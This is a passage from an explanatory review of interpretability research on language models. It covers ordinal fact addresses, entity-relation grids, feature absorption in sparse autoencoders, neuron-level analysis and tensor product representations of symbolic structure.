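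A single "is a" direction also can't represent a branching hierarchy, only a chain such as *poodle*, *dog*, *animal*, although the study did not test is-a hierarchies. If *dog* to *animal* and *cat* to *animal* both point in the same direction, all three concepts lie on one line. *Dog* and *cat* must then either coincide or be linked by that direction, which would make one a kind of the other. The probe can still be approximately right within small neighbourhoods, and its scores for family trees were well above chance.

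### An address for each fact

A model could also answer questions about a prompt by finding the right sentence and reading off the rest. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, argues that models find the sentence by its place in the order of facts. For "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", Zhou measured the activation at the end of the prompt after "What does Alice eat?" and again after "What does Bob eat?" The hypothesis is

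activation = part for the context + address of the fact asked about

Subtracting one activation from the other removes the context and leaves the address of the second fact minus the address of the first. Zhou averages this difference over many prompts and calls the result the ordinal vector.

Switching the question from Alice to Bob changes the activation by some vector. Reversing the order of the two sentences changed the sign of this vector in all 14 models that Zhou tested, as expected if the activation represents a place in the list. If it represented the name Alice or Bob, the vector would be the same in either order.

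In ordinary lists, the second name is also the subject of the second fact, so Zhou used facts with two subjects to separate the name's position from the fact's position. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activation for a question about Carol matched the second fact's address in at least 96% of cases.

Zhou then added ordinal vectors to activations in new prompts with four facts. Suppose a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is about Petra. Adding the vector from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth".

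| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the ordinal vector, new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between vectors for opposite orders | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Intended answer after adding the vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Intended answer after inserting the prompt's own activation for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
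| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of names | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The ordinal vector also wasn't specific to one relation. A vector made from sentences about eating, rescaled to a suitable length, worked nearly as well on sentences about owning, visiting or playing as vectors made from those sentences. When Zhou added filler text to change the distances between facts, the vector's effect still matched the fact's place in the order far more often than its distance from the question.

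Zhou also transplanted whole activations between prompts. In one case, the question was about the first fact in Gemma's prompt, and the correct answer was "apple crumble". Zhou inserted an activation from another prompt, whose question was about its second fact, "baked trout". Gemma answered "pear tart", the second fact in its own prompt. At a much later layer, the same swap produced "baked apple crumble", with "baked" coming from the other prompt. By that layer, the activation evidently contained part of the answer, not just the position of the fact to look up.

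OLMo-2-7B learned this scheme during training. After 5 billion tokens, the vectors for the two sentence orders had a cosine of +0.98, as we would expect if the model represented the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine had fallen to −0.61. The model could still answer only half of the questions at that point, so the organisation by order appeared before the model could use it reliably.

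Order of mention only partly explains these activations. Fact addresses accounted for 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, but only 29% in Gemma. The ordinal vector also succeeded less often in short paragraphs, at rates of 44.5% in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama. In lists of eight facts, the later addresses were close together, and the success rate in Qwen fell to 33.7%.

### A grid of entities and relations

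A text may give several attributes of the same person, such as a birthplace, a home and a favourite city. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models store each attribute in a cell with two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. For example, in "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", Phoenix is in cell (1, 1), Perm in (1, 2), Austin in (2, 1) and Berlin in (2, 2).

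Dai and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with short stories about people, products, jobs, objects and cities. A typical story had three entities with four relations each. They trained a linear regression to predict both coordinates from the activation at the attribute, such as *Berlin*. At layer 15, the regression predicted the coordinates almost perfectly with two to five dimensions, but it did poorly when the coordinates were assigned at random. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted in two dimensions.

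They also tested whether the models use this grid. They asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the answer is Berlin. To find it, the model has to take the relation from Perm and the entity from Jose. When the researchers shifted the activation for the example attribute by one relation, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. Shifting the entity coordinate worked the same way. Disturbing attributes along the grid directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

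In another test, the researchers moved an attribute's activation across the plane. The attribute's score was highest near the centre of its own cell and fell smoothly with distance. The boundaries between cells lie where one attribute's score overtakes another's, so the sharp division comes partly from picking the highest score, just as a category's boundary can come from a researcher's choice of threshold.

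A model can form a correct grid and still answer incorrectly. In texts where the CEO was female and the nurse male, Dai and colleagues could identify the right person from Tulu-2-13B's activation at the gender word 94% of the time. They estimate that the model's own answers to such cases in an earlier study were right only about 56% of the time, presumably because it followed the stereotype.

### Meaning or order of mention

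The entity coordinate in the grid must largely reflect order, because the regression recovers which entity came first even though the names change from story to story. It is less clear what the relation coordinate reflects. Dai and colleagues kept the first entity's relations in their original order and shuffled those of the others. A regression trained on the original stories could still predict the coordinates in the shuffled ones, and one trained on the shuffled stories could predict those in the originals, with an R² of around 0.8. So the relation coordinate doesn't simply reflect an attribute's position within its entity's description.

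The shuffling doesn't separate the meaning of a relation from the order in which the story introduces it. In the published examples about cities, the first person's birthplace comes first, followed by their home, the city they love and the city they dislike. A regression could therefore map "birthplace" to 1 and "home" to 2 without using order. Another result suggests that the representations reflect meaning. The researchers wrote stories in which different groups of relations were similar, such as "works as" and "serves as" or "hates being" and "dislikes being". Attributes with similar relations were close together in the grid's space, and the groups changed with the meaning.

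The grid also transferred unevenly between topics. Dai and colleagues improved the transfer by adding a correction to each activation, calculated separately for each cell. Applying the correction requires already knowing which cell an attribute belongs to, so the improvement is weak evidence for a shared grid. A better test would vary the order in which the first entity introduces the relations from story to story. If *birthplace* kept its coordinate, the coordinate would represent the relation's meaning rather than its place in the order.

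Zhou's results also conflict with a perfect grid, at least at the end of the question. In a grid, a step from Alice to Bob plus a step from "eats" to "carries" should equal the combined step. Zhou tested this with four facts about two people who each eat one thing and carry another. In Qwen, the vector for the combined step gave the intended answer in 68.5% of cases, while the sum of the separate steps did so in 43.8%. Fact addresses predict such a mismatch, because four places in a list needn't form a parallelogram. But the cosine between the predicted and measured mismatches was only 0.38 to 0.47, so fact addresses don't fully explain the mismatch either.

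The ordinal vector and the Polar Probe's relation vectors are partly compatible, because a model could use an ordinal address to find a fact and a different representation for its content. The questions about a simple list all use the same relation, so subtracting one activation from another removes whatever represents that relation. Zhou's sentence reversals show that the question's activation identifies a fact by its place, but they don't rule out a representation of what the fact means. Diego-Simón and colleagues randomised the order of sentences and still recovered relations in new graphs, so order of mention alone can't explain their result.

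A model needs more than the place of a fact such as "Alice loves Bob" to answer a question about it, because "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" concern the same fact but have different answers. Zhou found that the activation reflects both the fact and which part of it is missing, which resembles a symbolic structure with roles and fillers. When a vector was used to change the missing part, Qwen gave the intended person in 52% of cases, Gemma in 65% and Llama in 34%. The directions were similar for loving, trusting, helping, visiting and paying.

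This direction may represent either the role of the person loved or just the second place in the sentence. Zhou tested it on active sentences, where the two always coincide. The passive "Bob is loved by Alice" keeps Bob in the same role but moves Bob to the front. Applying the vector from active sentences to passive ones would show which of the two it represents. The questions would also need varied wording, since "whom" and "who" may produce a difference by themselves.

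Running the Polar Probe on the same prompts would test both accounts together. Reversing the order of the facts should flip the ordinal vector at the end of the question but leave the relation vectors between entities unchanged. Swapping Alice and Bob within a fact should flip the relation vector between them but leave the ordinal vector unchanged.

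## Sparse features and the general feature that falls silent

The Polar Probe and the ordinal vector both require a researcher to choose a relation in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations alone. These features are a leading candidate for the distinct units inside a model. If they are such units, we can look for containment by checking when they are active. Whenever a "dog" feature is active, an "animal" feature should be active too, but not the other way round. In practice, the general feature is often inactive when a specific one is active, probably because of how the autoencoder learns.

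### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

Each feature i has two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ detects the feature in an activation h, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds h:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

rebuilt h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The number fᵢ is the feature's strength, and a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts the vectors, along with the constants bᵢ and c, to make this total as small as possible over many activations:

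|h − rebuilt h|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error of the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, published dictionaries contain about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy of features by implication, in which one feature is the parent of another if it fires every time the other does. Researchers can check this form of entailment by counting tokens. It is directional, because "animal" should fire whenever "cat" does but not the reverse.

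### Why training silences "animal"

Suppose the activation for animals in general is (1, 0), and dogs add a part of their own at right angles to it, so the activation for a dog is (1, 1). Each of the following dictionaries rebuilds both activations perfectly with decoder vectors of length 1:

| Decoder vectors | What fires on a dog | Penalty for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | both features, at strength 1 | 2 |
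| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | only the second, at strength 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours the merged dictionary because its loss is lower. Its "dog" feature already includes the animal part, so its "animal" feature must be inactive on dogs, or the copy would contain that part twice. An encoder vector of (1, −1) does this, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). The "animal" feature now activates only for animals that aren't dogs, although the activation for a dog still contains the animal part.

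Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the penalty. Their proof lets the merged vector be (1, 1), which is longer than 1, so the penalty for a dog falls all the way from 2 to 1. This overstates the saving, since doubling the length of any decoder vector halves the strength it needs without changing what it represents. But the argument also works with the length fixed at 1. If the "dog" feature includes only a fraction δ of the animal part, the penalty for a dog is

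(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Because it decreases throughout, training can move gradually towards full absorption. In designs that keep only the k strongest features, merging frees a place for another feature, which creates a similar incentive.

The researchers confirmed the effect on artificial activations made from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one direction occurred only together with a more common one, the feature for the common direction stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, while the features for the other two directions stayed intact. Absorption can also be partial. When the rarer direction occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both.

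In these tests the researchers put the hierarchy into the data themselves, so the missing entailment can only have come from the autoencoder.

### The word "short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues studied real models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is indisputable. "Short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" should never fire without a feature for "starts with S".

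One dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B had a feature that looked like "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word did. The decoder vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the S direction as the main feature does when it fires. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature. Removing only the part of it outside the S direction had no significant effect. The model therefore represented "short" as starting with S and used this information, although the dictionary's general feature missed the word.

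Feature splitting is a milder effect than absorption. It occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. In another dictionary, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case l and another on those starting with a capital L. Anyone looking for "starts with L" can combine the two. Absorption is harder to notice because the feature still seems general and its exceptions look arbitrary.

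To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for that letter. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

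The measure requires a cosine of only 0.025, which about one in nine random directions would exceed in 2,304 dimensions, so it relies mostly on the size of the effect. It also misses cases where several features share the absorbed part or the main feature fires weakly. The researchers think it probably underestimates absorption overall.

Absorption may explain some of the poor matches that Zhang and colleagues found between features and nested spellings. It also complicates Diera and Scherp's attempt to remove the features that carry hypernymy, because specific features may hold part of the general information.

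### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before it. On Gemma 2 2B, the five dictionaries ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 features. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five dictionaries, so the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct each activation as well as they can without the rest.

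In the dog example, suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is only in a larger one. If "animal" fires on a dog, the smallest dictionary's copy is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If "animal" stays silent, the copy is (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. Keeping "animal" silent now increases the error, and this increase can outweigh the benefit of merging.

The next table compares this method with a standard autoencoder of the same size, with an average of 40 features active per token.

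| | Standard | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. We should expect the small loss of accuracy, because absorption used the available features more efficiently.

The researchers also found absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" but also kept a feature for female names without these gaps.

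But nesting protects a general feature only from specific ones in later groups. If "mammal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 features, training favors merging them just as before. Five groups are also few for a hierarchy as deep as WordNet.

### Building the hierarchy in

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds entailment into the autoencoder's design. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 specific features, which operates only when the general feature fires and can activate only one specific feature at a time. The design follows Park and colleagues' formula, in which *corgi* is the sum of *dog* and a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Park also worked on this study.

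The researchers trained the autoencoder on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It rebuilt activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder and showed less absorption on first letters. Its strongest features for a sentence and its translation also overlapped more. To measure this, the researchers took the eight strongest features for the last token of each and counted those that appeared in only one set. The count can range from 0 to 16, and for English and French it averaged 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. The lower count may partly reflect coarser features, which coincide more easily.

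In this design a specific feature can't fire without its parent, so the entailment always holds and provides no information about the model. The features the autoencoder puts under each parent are more informative. A feature for question words had *what*, *where* and *who* beneath it, which is true containment. But a feature for marriage had engagement and divorce beneath it, though divorce is not a kind of marriage, and one for the Bay Area had Stanford, which is a part of the Bay Area, not a kind of it. The autoencoder seems to learn topics and subtopics, which only sometimes match is-a relations.

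### Explaining an activation one feature at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the autoencoder chooses its features. An ordinary encoder computes all the feature strengths at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the feature with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the feature just chosen.

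The method suits a hierarchy in which vectors at different levels are perpendicular while those at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues take this idea from Park and colleagues but strengthen it, requiring the vector for *animal* to be perpendicular to lower-level vectors in every branch, including those for types of rose.

Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. With separate features for "animal" and for what is specific to dogs, it reconstructs the dog activation (1, 1) in two steps. But if the dictionary contains the merged feature, that feature's dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the animal feature. The algorithm picks the merged feature first, which reconstructs the whole activation, so the animal feature doesn't activate. Any benefit from matching pursuit must therefore come from the dictionary that training produces.

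On artificial trees, training did produce a better dictionary. Costa and colleagues report that only their matching pursuit autoencoder preserved the structure both within and across levels. Nested autoencoders failed in their tests, although Bussmann and colleagues' nested autoencoder had recovered a similar tree almost perfectly. One difference is that Costa and colleagues made concepts at the same level overlap by controlled amounts, so the best tool may depend on how much concepts overlap in real activations, which researchers don't yet know. Their large-scale tests used CLIP and DINOv2, which process images, so they don't show how well matching pursuit recovers hierarchies in ordinary language models.

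### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

The separate and merged dictionaries both rebuild the dog and animal activations perfectly, so the activations alone can't show which dictionary is right. The sparsity penalty selects the merged one, while a nested loss or a built-in hierarchy favours the separate one. Because the selection comes from the tool in both cases, whether the "animal" feature fires or stays silent on dogs is poor evidence of whether the model has the hierarchy.

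Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. For hierarchies, the matching control would be to train the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and measure how much of WordNet it recovers.

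Stronger evidence comes from how the model's later layers respond. In the experiment on "short", removing the feature greatly changed the model's answer only while the feature still contained the S direction. Researchers could test meaning in a similar way by removing the animal part from a merged "dog" feature. If the model uses that part, it should become worse at saying that a dog is an animal but still distinguish dogs from cats.

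### Neurons as units

Studying neurons avoids the need to choose a dictionary, because neurons are parts of the model itself. A neuron in a feed-forward network computes one number from the incoming vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. This conclusion helped make sparse autoencoders popular.

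Recent studies have partly reversed the move away from neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons form as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the running total as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

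This is good evidence that a neuron usually does one thing at a time, but weaker evidence that each neuron stands for one concept, because a neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. The "John" neuron also shows that a distinct unit needn't be a concept that could take part in containment, because a program and an evangelist have little in common except the name.

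Two studies from the interpretability company Goodfire looked at how many jobs a neuron has. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single job or one far more important than the rest, though some had several jobs and no main one. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

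That estimate depends on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. As with Xiong's attributes, someone has to choose a cutoff to make the category sharp.

Neurons that are easy to interpret individually may still be hard to interpret together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. A concept such as *dog* may therefore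 correspond to a large group of neurons, each with a clear role.

Evidence from neurons also suggests that feature splitting is not purely an effect of the sparse autoencoder. Cammarata trained image models of different sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. A larger network has room for finer distinctions, which is enough to explain this without a sparsity penalty like the autoencoder's. Containment depends on whether a general car neuron keeps firing alongside the specific ones. If it stopped firing when they did fire, that gap would come from the network itself.

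## Replacing activations with symbolic structures

A list of active features doesn't record who did what to whom. McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks record this by attaching each word to a role. To test this, they wrote a formula that turns words and roles into vectors, then substituted these vectors for a network's activations. In most cases the network still answered correctly.

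### Binding items to roles

The formula is a tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to hold symbolic structures. Each item and each role, such as "first letter" or "subject", has a vector. To bind an item to a role, we multiply each coordinate of the item's vector by each coordinate of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. The sum of the matrices for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

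For example, let the letters a and b be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the roles "first" and "second" also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the strings "ab" and "ba" become

ab = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

ba = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two matrices differ, whereas adding the vectors for the letters gives (1, 1) for both strings. We can also read the letters back. For example, multiplying the matrix for "ba" by the vector for "first" gives (0, 1), the vector for b. Even if the role vectors aren't at right angles, there is still a vector that picks out each role exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

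Activations in a trained network don't look like tidy matrices, so McCoy and colleagues allow any linear map W and any constant c:

activation ≈ W(item₁ ⊗ role₁ + item₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + c

The symbol ⊗ stands for binding. Because W can stretch, skew and rotate the space, this claim doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the claim that is-a relations appear as right angles. It can still be tested. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ, because the terms for Q and S cancel.

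### Fitting the formula to a network

The procedure is called DISCOVER. An early version appeared in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (2019), which studied networks that read one item at a time. Suppose a network reverses lists of letters. Its encoder compresses "Q M Z" into a single vector, and its decoder produces "Z M Q" from that vector.

The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the positions that the encoder tracks. They then adjust the item vectors, the role vectors, W and c until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, without training the decoder further, they give it the formula's vectors for new lists instead of the encoder's. The approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder's whole output is still correct.

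| Role scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" |
|---|---|
| From the left | second |
| From the right | third from last |
| From both ends | second from the left and third from last |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| No order | present |

McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When letter positions were counted from both ends, the average approximation accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 for the other. Counting only from the left generally worked better for copying, and only from the right for reversing, but neither was enough for most of the interleaving networks.

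These differences show that the formula doesn't fit everything. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles but always did worse than the scheme with 21 positions counted from both ends, so the number of roles doesn't explain the differences. The scheme without order failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The structure in a network's vectors therefore seems to depend on what its task requires.

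### Sentences packed into a full stop

Language models spread a text over many activations, so McCoy and colleagues looked for one that might represent a whole sentence. They chose the activation at the final full stop, the first position where the model has processed the entire sentence. For each of seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from this activation. They then gave the decoder vectors from the formula instead.

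The formula worked perfectly for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" when the roles were subject, verb and object. For more complex sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. The activation at the full stop therefore seems mainly to record word order.

The decoder often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real activations it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from real activations and 96% from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the structure of the real activations is only approximately symbolic, and that the formula is a cleaner version of it.

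However, the decoder only had to recover the words. Anything else in the activation, such as how plausible the sentence is, would count as noise in this test. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fitted the same kind of formula to simple sentences. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors for models designed to summarise a text in one vector, but only "over 60%" for ordinary language models. A formula can therefore preserve all the words and still leave out a substantial part of the activation.

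### Six tasks in one language model

An extra decoder can't show whether the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's activations with the formula's vectors and let the model write its own answers. They made the replacement at every layer, for every input token whose activation could vary between questions. Because this takes a lot of computation, they did it for only one model.

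The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of grammatical change: active to passive, past to present, and statement to question. GPT-OSS's own accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the rest.

The role schemes differed in whether an activation encoded only its own token or all the tokens so far, and in whether the roles were positions in the text or positions in the task, such as "second letter in list x". The best scheme in all six tasks used task positions and encoded all the tokens so far. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation at *helped* also encodes *spy* as the subject. With this scheme, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own. Task positions had a small advantage over text positions in the grammatical tasks.

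The formula replaces the model's processing of the question, but not the calculation of the answer. For "7 + −6 * 3", the formula adds a separate term for each token, and a sum of separate terms cannot in general equal a product. The formula can supply the numbers and their roles, but GPT-OSS still has to multiply −6 by 3 as it writes the answer. McCoy and colleagues likewise say they describe the structure of the activations, and leave open how the network produces and processes them.

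The formula has a simple form but many fitted parameters. For GPT-OSS, W alone has about 14 million per layer. Only 13,718 arithmetic questions of the kind tested are possible, and the researchers used 78% of them for fitting. Success on the rest is therefore less impressive than success on sentences, where the possible combinations far outnumber the examples.

### Changing one part of the structure

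If a representation is a sum of bound pairs, we can edit one pair and leave the others alone. To move *clever* from the lawyer to the doctor in "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", we would compute

new activation = old activation − (*clever* as object adjective) + (*clever* as subject adjective)

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. The table shows some of these edits.

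| Edit | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic question | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

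The researchers also applied each edit to every later token that, according to the formula, should encode the word. When they edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less well. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's token and spreads information about its role over several tokens.

Moving a word to another role usually also moves it to another position, so the edits might have changed only word order. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

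- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both cases, *popular* moves from fifth to eighth place and ends up describing the librarian. In the first sentence, it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, while in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits only changed word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. The matching edit always worked on these sentences, and the other edit never did.

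The result was less clear for some sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit still succeeded in 39% to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical roles in these tasks, but position seems to contribute too.

### What a good approximation proves

A network could pass the replacement test without binding anything. It might have an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "C in third place", and add these vectors up. The prediction about QMZ and VMZ would still hold. In the example with "ab" and "ba", each pairing of a letter and a role has its own cell in the matrix, so W could turn each cell into an arbitrary vector, which would make the formula a lookup table.

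McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with two artificial networks, one that used tensor products and one that gave each pair its own random vector. DISCOVER approximated both very well. The researchers then withheld some pairs from the fitting. For example, they left out C in third place but kept C in other places and other letters in third place. The formula then predicted the withheld pairs only for the network that used tensor products.

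They repeated this test on the trained networks and compared the results with a strong guessing baseline. If n pairs are new, a guesser who knows which items are left over places them all correctly with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/120 for five. Nearly all the networks clearly beat this baseline.

In the data used to tune the method, approximations of three language models were 86% to 90% accurate on five new item-role pairs. This accuracy is the study's best evidence for parts that recombine. Without a penalty on large item and role vectors, the approximations got none of these pairs right, so a formula can fit the familiar pairs and still miss the pattern behind them.

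Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was the main exception. With two new pairs, accuracy in the tuning data was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. There are only ten digits, so the formula may have had too few examples to learn how digits combine with positions. Or GPT-OSS may represent numbers in a way that doesn't follow this formula.

Even where the test succeeded, the network had probably been trained on all the pairs, because McCoy and colleagues withheld them only from the formula. Other studies have found that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for combinations in its training data, so a regular pattern among its vectors doesn't guarantee that it can extend the pattern to new combinations.

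The method also needs a person to propose the roles, and a scheme that passes the test may be richer than the one the network uses. For example, a scheme that uses positions from both ends would pass on a network that tracks only positions from the left. The fit does not identify a particular way of binding either, because W can turn tensor products into several other schemes.

Some independent evidence supports the general idea. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a network that plays Othello. It finds that the network's directions for the state of each square can be built from one set of vectors for squares and another for colours. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) finds that probes identified who did what to whom with about 98% accuracy from full activations, but did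 little better than chance from a component that represents only which concepts are active.

### Meanings that overlap by degrees

All the tasks in these replacement tests have exact rules, and a short program could solve them. Everyday meaning is less exact. A piano can be somewhat beautiful and rather soft, and people who find something beautiful may also tend to find it soft. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce such associations.

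They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. They averaged a model's activations over four short prompts to get a vector for each word. For each of 32 scales, they then averaged the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *terrible*, to get a direction called a semantic axis. They studied Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B in detail, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

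A word's position along an axis correlated with people's ratings on all 32 scales, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. If people's ratings on two scales rose and fell together, the corresponding axes also tended to have a high cosine similarity. The top three directions explained more than 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller Llama and more than 33% in the larger one. If all 32 axes had been at right angles, any three directions could have explained only about 9%.

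The overlap also affected what the models wrote. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked, for example, whether a model associated *piano* more with *soft* or *hard*. They then shifted the activations for *piano* along a different axis, such as beautiful to ugly, and asked again. The effect on the soft-hard scale was roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between the two axes.

Geometry predicts this. If the axis for *beautiful* is (1, 0) and the axis for *soft* is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6, and moving a word one unit towards *beautiful* also moves it 0.6 units towards *soft*. The experiment adds evidence that this relationship persists through the model's later layers and affects its answers. Axes with little overlap served as a natural control, and shifts of the same relative size along them had little effect.

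The spillover was much weaker in the 70B model, but the effect on the intended scale was also weaker, by a factor of about ten. The larger model therefore seems harder to steer in general, rather than better at keeping the axes apart. It's also unclear how much of the overlap comes from the scales themselves. *Beautiful* is a compliment as well as a description, so an axis built from such words will include some general approval.

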